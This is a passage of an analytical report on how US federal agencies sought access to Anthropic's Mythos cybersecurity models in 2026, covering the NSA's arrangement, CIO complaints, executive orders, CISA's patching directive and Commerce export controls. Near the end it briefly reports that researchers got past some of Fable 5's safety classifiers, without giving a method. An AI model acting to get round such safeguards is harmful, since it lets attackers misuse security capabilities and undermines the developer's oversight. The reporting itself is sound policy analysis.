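Anthropic was well placed to explain what Mythos could do. CIOs needed to know this even if they had no access to the model, because attackers might soon have something similar. But the company could not tell them whether the White House would object to a purchase, or who in the government would accept the risk of sending an agency's code to an outside company. Anthropic was also an interested party, since it was selling the model and suing the government in two cases.

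An executive order on AI, expected in May, would have covered how the government analyzes AI-driven cyberthreats and given intelligence and security agencies access to advanced models, according to Washington Technology. Trump put off signing it because he thought it might hinder innovation.

### The NSA's agreement with Anthropic

While civilian agencies waited, the White House made an exception for the NSA. On May 24 The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reported that Wiles had personally approved an arrangement for the agency to keep using Anthropic's models. The Decoder cited a New York Times article based on unnamed current and former US officials, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran in full as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026).

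According to those officials, Wiles had authorized the NSA to continue using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation. When the article appeared, Anthropic and the government were still finalizing a classified contract to maintain that access. The contract left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had insisted on in its own negotiations. It was also to include an exception to keep the NSA from using the model on Americans' data.

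This was close to one of the two limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept in February. The intelligence agencies gave up less by agreeing to it, because the law already prohibits the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence in the United States and restricts how they collect information on Americans abroad. The article does not mention Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous weapons.

The exception was partly due to a shortage of chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchips, and the classified networks did not have enough of them. Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. The Decoder called Mythos "supposedly the only short-term fix" for the NSA's classified networks, a stronger claim than the Times made. The agencies could also do some of the work on unclassified networks, although former intelligence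 officials warned that this might expose secrets. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate deal to use OpenAI's models.

The Times did not explain how the contract would fit with the Pentagon's surviving designation. A procurement rule might not have covered free access to Mythos Preview, but that is harder to argue for a contract. Wiles's approval shows that the White House was willing to make an exception, but not which law allowed it.

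Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment, and White House spokesman Steven Cheung criticized the article for relying on "unverified claims". The officials told the Times that the White House wanted to use the contract as a model for agreements with other AI companies. They described no plan to extend it to the civilian agencies that had been asking for Mythos since April.

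## What agency technology chiefs said they wanted in June 2026

By June 10, eight weeks had passed since Greg Barbaccia, the federal CIO, told departments to expect more information about Mythos "in the coming weeks". That morning, Nextgov/FCW published the story by Kelley and DiMolfetta, whose sources said ONCD, the White House cyber office, had told agency technology chiefs almost nothing. Most of what the public knows about the chiefs' complaints comes from this article.

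### Nextgov/FCW's reporting and Defense One's framing

Defense One, a sister publication, ran the story on June 11 with nearly the same text, though it dropped "significantly" from a sentence about how much Mythos could help hackers. Washington Technology, another sister publication, carried it under the original headline. The three versions should count as one report.

Nextgov/FCW wrote in its summary line that agency technology leaders lacked clear direction on how to access and implement the model. Defense One used stronger language, writing that the White House "has remained mum as agencies clamor for new AI tools" after a court had "slapped down" its attempt to ban Anthropic's products. Defense One's editor also inserted a note about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's designation of Anthropic and President Trump's post, and the note misdescribed the March ruling.

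Kelley and DiMolfetta did not mention the ban, the designation or the lawsuits in their story. In the remarks published, none of their sources blamed the silence on the February dispute. A reader of Defense One's version would naturally conclude that the White House was silent because it resented its defeat in court. That may be true, but the suggestion comes from the editor, not the reporting.

Barbaccia and an OMB spokesperson had both discussed Mythos on the record in April, though neither gave agencies any instructions, so "mum" is also too strong for the White House as a whole. The sources were mainly complaining about ONCD.

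### The complaints

Complaints differed by agency. Some CIOs mainly wanted to know why they did not have Mythos. The first of the five sources said they were frustrated that private companies were using such models while many CIOs "are arbitrarily blocked". Anthropic had just expanded Project Glasswing, so the comparison with the private sector was fair.

Other CIOs objected that they had no direction on how they would use Mythos to scan for flaws. The reporters' "would" suggests that most of these CIOs did not have the model either and were trying to plan for it. It is reasonable to want direction in advance, since an agency needs time to find staff to check the results.

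A third complaint was the lack of briefings. "Nobody briefed us on [Mythos]," the second source said, adding that there had been "zero communication on the topic from ONCD." The source probably meant that nobody from the White House had given a briefing, because Washington Technology had reported a week earlier that Anthropic briefed agency CIOs in May. But nobody has published a list of who attended, and the source may have worked at an agency that missed those briefings.

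ONCD could have answered this last complaint most easily. Access depended on Anthropic as well as the White House, and directions for scanning would have taken time to write. But ONCD could have told CIOs in April what it knew and what it had not yet decided, without committing itself to anything.

The first source also complained that ONCD had largely prevented technology leaders from making decisions about AI models, while spending much of its energy discussing AI policy with industry. Axios's reporting gives some support to the complaint about industry, since it mentioned companies and trade groups, but not agency CIOs, among those who discussed the White House's draft guidance in April.

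The claim about decisions covers AI models in general, not just Anthropic's. If it is accurate, a CIO who gave up on Mythos might not have been able to choose a rival product.

### Who the five sources were

Kelley and DiMolfetta described their sources only as five people "familiar with the matter" who wanted anonymity to speak candidly about problems with the White House. They did not identify any of the five as a CIO. The first source spoke of CIOs in the third person. The second said "us" and so probably worked for an agency. The third had talked with at least three federal CIOs and was therefore passing on what others had said. The article attributes nothing to the fifth person individually.

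Very few CIOs, or even none, may have complained directly to the reporters. The article refers to "many" frustrated technology leaders, but its only count is the third source's "at least three", which is how many CIOs that source had talked to, not how many were unhappy.

The reporters also did not name any agency among the complainants. Nothing in the article indicates that the Treasury was one of them, though its request in April makes it an obvious candidate. ONCD did not respond to the reporters' request for comment, and Anthropic declined to comment.

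Anonymity is normal in a story like this because officials who criticize the White House by name may lose their jobs, but it makes the story hard to check. For example, an official at a department with a poor security record might prefer to blame ONCD, and readers could not tell.

### The alleged "general prohibition"

The most serious claim in the article, which comes from the first source alone, is that someone had imposed a "general prohibition" on anyone who wanted to engage with Anthropic further. The reporters quoted only the words "general prohibition" and paraphrased the rest. They did not say who imposed the prohibition, when, or whether it was in writing. The source presumably meant ONCD, since the surrounding sentences are about it.

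No formal government-wide ban was in force at the time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had issued an injunction in March that barred 17 agencies from furthering the president's post through any "guidance, directive, communication, or instruction". That wording is broad enough to cover an informal email from an agency's leaders telling staff to avoid Anthropic because of the post.

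In April the government told the court that the agencies had notified their personnel of the injunction and distributed copies, according to MLex. GSA had also promised to offer Anthropic's models in GSA Chat, which would be odd if a general prohibition kept the other agencies from talking to the company.

But the injunction gave no agency a right to Mythos, and an agency could still turn Anthropic down for ordinary reasons.

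ONCD's position was less clear because the injunction did not cover it directly. But in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California warned that the Executive Office of the President, which includes ONCD, could not act in concert with any of the 17 agencies in a way that violated the order.

Whether a prohibition was legal therefore depended largely on the reason for it. If ONCD had told the Treasury to avoid Anthropic because of the president's post, the Treasury would have violated the injunction by complying, and ONCD might have been in trouble for helping. If ONCD had instead asked agencies to wait while it settled security questions, the injunction would probably not have applied. The first source's word "arbitrarily" suggests that CIOs had not heard any convincing reason.

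Two simpler explanations are also possible. The first source may have been talking about a part of the Pentagon, where there was a prohibition because the designation under section 4713 still barred Anthropic from the department's contracts. Or the source may have been describing an instruction to leave negotiations over Mythos to the White House. The word "further" fits that reading fairly well, since it implies that some contact was acceptable, and CIOs had attended Anthropic's briefings a month before.

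My best reading of the evidence would be an informal hold on new dealings, but nobody has published a document that would settle it.

### The guidance the sources asked for

The first item below follows from the alleged prohibition, and three come from Kelley and DiMolfetta's summary of what ONCD had failed to explain. The sources did not publish a list of demands.

- **Whether agencies may deal with Anthropic.** A CIO needed to know if the White House would object to a meeting, a trial or a purchase.
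- **How to get access.** Barbaccia's April email had given no procedure for requesting the model. Agencies did not know whether to apply to Anthropic themselves or wait for the White House to arrange something.
- **How to implement the model.** The article does not define this. It presumably covers where the model would run, who could use it and how it would connect to an agency's systems.
- **How to use it for scans.** The CIOs wanted to search their networks for vulnerabilities, and some had no direction on how to go about it.

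An agency would soon have faced further questions that none of the sources raised in print. What follows is inference from how the model works and from the rules agencies already had to follow.

Federal agencies use a program called FedRAMP to certify that a cloud service is safe enough for government data. GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude at the program's High level in June 2025, according to the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview ten months later, so a careful CIO would have wanted to know whether the authorization covered the new model, particularly before sending it the source code of a tax or benefits system.

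Another question is what to do with the results. If Mythos found a serious flaw in a commercial product, the agency would normally tell the supplier. But other agencies probably ran the same product and would want to know at once, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret to exploit it. A CIO could not decide alone whom to tell. The agency would also need to know who would pay for the scans, and who would take the blame if one disrupted a live system.

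### The case for ONCD

The fourth source was more sympathetic to the White House. This person agreed there were frustrations but said CIOs did not all share the same concerns. Some were more eager for Mythos than others, depending partly on how mature their agency's cybersecurity was. An agency that already had a long list of unpatched flaws might gain little from a tool that found more.

That was also the point of the source's "silver bullet" remark. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, said much the same on the record the day the story appeared, telling reporters, "Nothing's a magic wand when it comes to vulnerability remediation," according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Neither remark justifies failing to communicate or keeping the model from an agency that has the staff to use it.

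The fourth source also said that ONCD had been lobbying for broader access to advanced models "in some cases", but that its approach "may not be uniform". The first source described the office as an obstacle. Both accounts could be right if ONCD was stopping agencies from making their own arrangements while pressing for a central one. Washington Technology reported on June 11 that officials had in fact spent the previous few weeks discussing a plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks, though its sources did not say what part ONCD played.

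ONCD may also have had little it could safely tell anyone, because any instructions it sent agencies in May might have been out of date within days. That month, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony, and he did not sign a reduced version until June 2. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had no advance notice of the postponement.

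The office was also small. Trump's budget proposed keeping it at 85 full-time employees while cutting its funding by $3 million, and Kelley and DiMolfetta reported that several top officials, including the head of policy, had recently made plans to leave. These are decent explanations for slow guidance but less persuasive ones for eight weeks of near-silence, since very few people would have been needed to send a short email saying that the policy was still under discussion.

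### Support from other reporting

Of the article's claims that have support elsewhere, the demand for Mythos is the best established. CyberScoop reported in April that agencies were trying on their own to obtain access, and it quoted Barbaccia by name on how much CIOs still wanted to learn. Neither point depends on the five anonymous sources.

A news report from before Trump signed the June order, reposted by the website SarkariForms, also gives some support to the claim that ONCD was controlling access. It said the White House had chosen Cairncross to lead its response to Mythos. According to people familiar with the matter, his moves to control access had frustrated administration officials who wanted more say. This is close to what the first source told Nextgov/FCW. However, the repost does not make clear which outlet did the reporting, the officials in it were not necessarily CIOs, and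 some of the same people may have talked to both sets of reporters.

Frazier, a legal scholar writing for Lawfare a week before the complaints became public, thought ONCD was not using its expertise to coordinate the government's response to AI. He cited a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. Officials and industry figures had also questioned whether Cairncross had the expertise to lead on cybersecurity, a field in which he told the Senate he had no technical background.

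Frazier put part of the blame on Congress, which had given ONCD a broad mission but few powers of its own, so its influence depends on the director's standing with the president. Frazier's criticism of ONCD's leadership on national policy makes the CIOs' complaints more believable, but Frazier did not report that any agency had asked for Mythos and received no answer.

The closest match is Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), published on June 17. A US official said that CISA had received the model about a week earlier, but that ONCD had not yet set clear parameters for using it. If so, even the agency responsible for defending civilian networks lacked the directions other agencies' CIOs had requested. DiMolfetta also wrote this story, and the official may have been one of the original five sources, so it adds a specific case but is not independent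 confirmation.

No other outlet seems to have confirmed the "general prohibition". The later court record is weak evidence against a lasting one, because Lin noted in August that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". Those talks might have been compatible with a hold on individual agencies in June, particularly if the White House was conducting them.

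### What CIOs did in the meantime

The third source said CIOs were interested in using advanced models to find flaws but "know they can't wait for access". Several had asked private companies to help them learn about Mythos and protect their networks from attackers using AI. They were also working with industry on three measures that did not require Mythos.

Agency technology chiefs wanted to speed up patching. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. AI makes this comparison faster, so an agency that used to have weeks to install a patch may now have much less time.

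The technology chiefs also wanted to hear about vulnerabilities as quickly as possible. The suppliers in Project Glasswing were likely to find many flaws in their own products. An agency that gets early warning can disconnect an exposed system or restrict access to it before a patch is ready.

Finally, they were trying to automate more of the repair work. In a typical automated system, software keeps an inventory of the agency's computers, matches it against newly announced flaws, and installs the patches on a few test machines before sending them to the rest. Staff deal only with the cases that go wrong. Automation matters more as the number of patches grows, because an agency that handles each one by hand will eventually fall behind.

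The article gives no figures on these measures, so readers can't tell how far the CIOs had got with them. The measures were sensible whether or not the White House answered, because an agency with Mythos would need fast patching even more than one without it.

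## The orders of June 2026 and CISA's access to Mythos Preview

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, and a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI on June 5. CISA issued a binding directive on June 10, the day the CIOs' complaints appeared. None of these documents gave civilian CIOs a procedure for requesting Mythos or instructions for using it, so their complaint was fair on that practical question.

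### The executive order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two weeks after postponing it. The signed version relied on AI companies to volunteer their models instead of requiring safety tests, which Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) called a "hands-off approach".

In the clause that mattered most to CIOs, Trump gave CISA 30 days to release directives and "other guidance as appropriate", partly to make it easier to get cybersecurity tools, including the most cyber-capable AI models. According to the text in the Federal Register, this help was for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

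CIOs now knew that CISA was supposed to help them, but CISA did not have Mythos on June 2. It also had to consult OMB, the national security adviser and the head of ONCD before issuing anything, so the office that CIOs blamed for the delay still had a say in the outcome.

The deadlines were also awkward, because CISA's guidance was due by July 2, but officials had until August 1 to develop the classified tests that would determine which models counted as "covered frontier models". For the first month or two, CISA was supposed to ease access to a class of models that might not yet have any members. Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate, and nothing in the order stopped CISA from helping agencies get it sooner, but a cautious official had a reason to wait. A frustrated CIO could not use the order to compel CISA to act, since it creates no right enforceable against the government.

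The order also asked officials to design a voluntary review of new models by August 1. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development belonged in the covered class. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump ruled out using this section to create a mandatory license or permit for new models.

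This review would not have helped a CIO much, because it was meant to give the government an early look at a model, and Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview to its partners two months earlier. The joint choice of partners might have helped more, since the government could have proposed some of its own agencies. But the stated aim was to protect critical infrastructure, and the order did not mention civilian departments as possible partners.

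The order gave OMB's director 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programs had money for developing AI tools that detect flaws. It did not ask OMB to write instructions for agencies on using such tools.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Treasury, whose CIO had been asking for Mythos since April, had to consult ONCD, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was supposed to keep organizations with Mythos from scanning the same program and each reporting the same flaw to its maintainers. It was also supposed to confirm that flaws were real, decide which were urgent and coordinate the distribution of patches.

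The change lowered the status of CISA, which had played the central role in identifying and warning about exploitable flaws. A late draft of the order already contained it, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

The administration launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It was mainly a way to coordinate repairs rather than order them. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, and that defenders in government and the private sector would get prioritized information on threats and fixes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs.

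Outside experts were skeptical of the government's promises but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). That would be useful to CIOs, who had been looking for earlier warning of flaws in the products they run. But the announcement did not offer agencies access to a model or a scan of the software they had written themselves.

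### The June 5 memorandum

In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", whereas civilian agencies had been offered help only "where appropriate".

The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. Trump addressed it to the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security secretaries, among others, so it partly covers some civilian CIOs. But it is little help with the tax, payroll and benefits systems that take up much of a civilian CIO's time.

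Most of its deadlines were also months away. OMB and the interagency committee on national security systems had until September 3 to issue a policy on using AI in those systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until October 3 to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors. The emphasis on several vendors predated the complaints about Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on April 30 that a draft already included this emphasis, along with provisions on the issues behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

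One clause in the memorandum could have made agencies more nervous about Anthropic. It requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts for national security systems with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or prevent the use of an AI system that a mission depends on. The Pentagon had raised the same fear about Claude. Trump named no company, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the clause is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

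Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing a model or sharing intelligence on threats. The NSA's arrangement with Anthropic would probably qualify. However, the memorandum does not mention the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, so the legal question about the NSA's contract remains unresolved.

### CISA's directive of June 10

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after the executive order. The directive changes how civilian agencies decide which flaws to fix first, and it combines and updates two earlier directives, from 2019 and 2021. One reason CISA (2026) gave for it is that attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw after the supplier releases a patch.

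An agency now has to consider four questions about each flaw, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which means that attackers have already used it somewhere?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the system?

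CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw in the public CVE catalog, but each agency has to answer the first one itself.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives a deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. The most dangerous combinations require a fix within three days, in some cases with a check for signs of a break-in. Others allow 14 or 60 days, and the least dangerous flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

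Suppose an agency learns of three flaws on the same day:

| Flaw | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records server: attackers have used the flaw elsewhere, but they cannot automate the attack and would get only partial control | 14 days | 14 days |
| Internet-facing login gateway: no known attacks, but attackers could automate one and take total control | 15 days, if rated critical | 3 days |
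| Public website: no known attacks, and attackers could not automate one and would get only partial control | 30 days, if rated high | 60 days |

Under the old rules, the agency would have started with the records server. CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, made known exploited flaws the top priority and normally allowed two weeks to fix recent ones. iTnews' *Tightened vulnerability remediation deadlines for US govt agencies* explains that the 2019 directive set the other two deadlines by a flaw's severity rating.

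The gateway now comes first, even though there is no evidence that anyone has attacked it. This makes sense if AI lets attackers turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, because an agency that waits for evidence of an attack may act too late. The agency also gets an extra month for the website, which frees up staff for the gateway.

If the agency takes the gateway off the internet, it gets 60 days to fix the flaw instead of three. If attackers start using the flaw while the gateway is still exposed, and CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, the agency must also look for signs of a break-in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's guidance for such cases, under which staff determine within two hours whether they need to investigate. They collect evidence and apply critical patches within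 a day, and finish a report within three days.

The law firm Wiley called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies have until December 7 to adopt them, and FedRAMP (2026) set the same deadline for cloud suppliers to adopt matching rules.

Wiley also pointed out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet added to its catalog. The first gap matters a great deal for Mythos, which is valuable largely because it finds unknown flaws. Such a flaw has no patch or CVE entry when Mythos finds it, so CISA has not published any answers about it. A flaw in software that the agency wrote for itself may never get a CVE entry. A CIO with Mythos would need a separate way to rank these findings.

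None of the key actions CISA listed in its announcement involves using an AI model. The directive was a sensible response to attackers with tools like Mythos, but it did not help agencies get such tools.

### OMB's memoranda

OMB could have answered the CIOs with a memorandum, but as of July 9 its public list on the White House website had none on Mythos or similar models. The five memoranda OMB had issued since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April covered inflation adjustments to penalties, purchases of commercial products, the reopening of the Department of Homeland Security, the logging of network activity, and the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The latest memorandum with AI in its title, from December 2025, was about keeping AI models unbiased.

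The list shows only titles, so one of these memoranda might include a relevant paragraph. OMB could also have written to CIOs privately, as Barbaccia did in April. But if it had sent them anything useful on Mythos, they would have had much less reason to complain.

### The plan for CISA to scan other agencies

While CIOs waited, officials were considering a way for agencies to benefit from Mythos without giving each one the model. CISA would coordinate the work and use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks for flaws, including those visible from the internet. Three sources, including a White House official, described the idea in Washington Technology's June 11 story.

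CISA already does something similar with a service called Cyber Hygiene, which scans agencies' internet-facing systems. The June directive requires agencies to keep giving Cyber Hygiene access, so CISA would not have to build a scanning program from scratch.

Small agencies would probably have been better off with this plan than with their own access. They would not have had to negotiate with Anthropic, pay for the model or find specialists to run it. If CISA had found a flaw in a product at one agency, it could have immediately warned every other agency that used the product.

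The plan would poorly serve a CIO like the Treasury's Sam Corcos, who wanted to search his department's own software. Cyber Hygiene cannot find flaws that an attacker could reach only from inside a network or with a password, and a Mythos scan from outside would miss similar flaws. Mythos can do much more with a program's source code, but CISA would not have the Treasury's code unless the department provided it. The Treasury would also have to wait its turn for a scan, and could not run another whenever its programmers changed the software.

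The sources did not say whether an agency could still get its own access to Mythos. If the White House intended central scanning to replace direct access, that would explain why some CIOs felt blocked, but it would not explain why nobody had told them about the plan.

CISA was also poorly equipped to take on the work. It had lost a third of its staff since early 2025, and Trump's budget proposal would cut as many as 766 more full-time employees, about a quarter of those left. It had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source told Axios in May that the agency was "at the table, not in the game" on the threat from Mythos and similar models.

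Staffing matters because people have to check what Mythos finds. CISA would have had to check findings for the whole civilian government or pass them unchecked to agencies, some of which had no one to check them either.

The agency had started hiring again by June. Its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people, 180 of them by the end of the month, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA to transform how it assesses cyber vulnerabilities and risks* (2026). But the first hires were for infrastructure security, emergency communications and coordination with the states, so they would not have added many people to scan federal networks. The executive order also directed the government's personnel office to expand its hiring program for cybersecurity specialists by August 1, which might have helped later.

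### CISA gets Mythos Preview

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, two months after Anthropic announced the model. The date comes only from the US official who spoke to Defense One, though a second anonymous person confirmed the access. In the June 11 story about central scanning, the White House official still called access "imminent".

A week later, CISA still had no clear parameters from ONCD. It needed to know at least whether it could scan other agencies' networks or only its own, whether it could put their source code into the model, and who should see the results. The central scanning plan could not really begin until someone settled the first question, and a CIO who asked CISA for help with Mythos would have found it still waiting for instructions.

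CISA's access was to Mythos Preview only. It did not extend to Mythos 5, which the government put under export control on June 12.

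## The export controls of June 12 and the agencies that lost access

Two days after Nextgov/FCW published the CIOs' complaints, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Although the order was aimed at foreign nationals, some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5. CISA kept access to Mythos Preview, the older model it had just received.

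### How the new models differ from Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. It was also much cheaper than Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Organizations that already had Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

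Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic offered to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block potentially harmful security work. When they block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

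That made Fable 5 a poor substitute for Mythos for a CIO. Anthropic cites searching for vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous task that the classifiers block, since an attacker and a defender would make the same request. An agency that wanted to search its own code still needed Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, which a CIO would have had to consider before sending the model any government code.

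### The order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The order required the company to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

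An export rule can apply inside the United States because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

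Such a notice is called an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. The department did not publish the order.

Mayer Brown had several doubts about the legality of Lutnick's order. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training. Anthropic's customers also use the models remotely and never receive a copy, and Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.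 The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

The law firm acknowledged that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

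### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on the day of the order, according to PBS. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

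The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus had been "hardened", which might take a few weeks. This argument is strange from a CIO's point of view, because finding and fixing flaws is a large part of hardening a system, and the CIOs wanted Mythos to do that. The need for hardening was a reason to keep the model from attackers, but also a reason to give it to agencies quickly.

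Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the flaws in the demonstration were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could also find. The company doubted that any developer could make safeguards perfect, and said that withdrawing a model over a narrow weakness would therefore "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by law.

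Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding. It later wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested both the original safeguards and a revised version and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That conclusion would be striking because Commerce had imposed the controls, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

The finding also does little to explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately left many of the safeguards off that model and relied on vetting its users instead. The official who spoke to Axios referred to a bypass of Mythos, while Anthropic and PBS referred to Fable 5.

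The export controls would make more sense as a response to a second concern. US officials worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). But an order covering one company or country would have been enough to address that concern.

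Just Security noted that some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic again, because no other AI company had received such an order. The suspicion was reasonable in mid-June. It became somewhat less so two weeks later, when OpenAI limited its own new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, though the government had not threatened OpenAI with criminal penalties, as it had Anthropic.

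Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that CAISI is the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI played only a peripheral part.

Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but Commerce does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore issue the order without giving the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, a formal opportunity to explain how it would affect the agency's analysts.

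### How a rule about foreigners reached the NSA

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that Friday night.

Peter Swire, a law professor who has long worked on privacy and encryption policy, told Scientific American that export controls were the legal tool but that the real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included". The official's remark about keeping the model locked down supports his view. So does the government's later decision to loosen the rule by approving a list of American institutions, whose American staff had not formally needed a license.

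The NSA employs only US citizens, so its analysts were not among the foreign nationals Lutnick had named. The letter also covered "transfer (in-country)", which normally means a handover within a foreign country, though Axios described it as "domestic transfer", which might seem to include supplying a federal agency. The order would probably have allowed Anthropic to supply the NSA if the company could have done so separately from its other customers.

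Some NSA analysts nevertheless heard on Friday, June 19, that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to one of two anonymous people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency had been using Mythos Preview since at least April, despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

The date is puzzling because Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for all its customers a week earlier. The NSA may have had a separate copy that kept working, or it may have taken a week to tell its staff. Either way, the analysts had the new model for ten days at most.

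There are three accounts of why the agencies lost access to Mythos. Defense One attributed the loss to the export controls, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. This explanation is the simplest and is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it cut off everyone's access.

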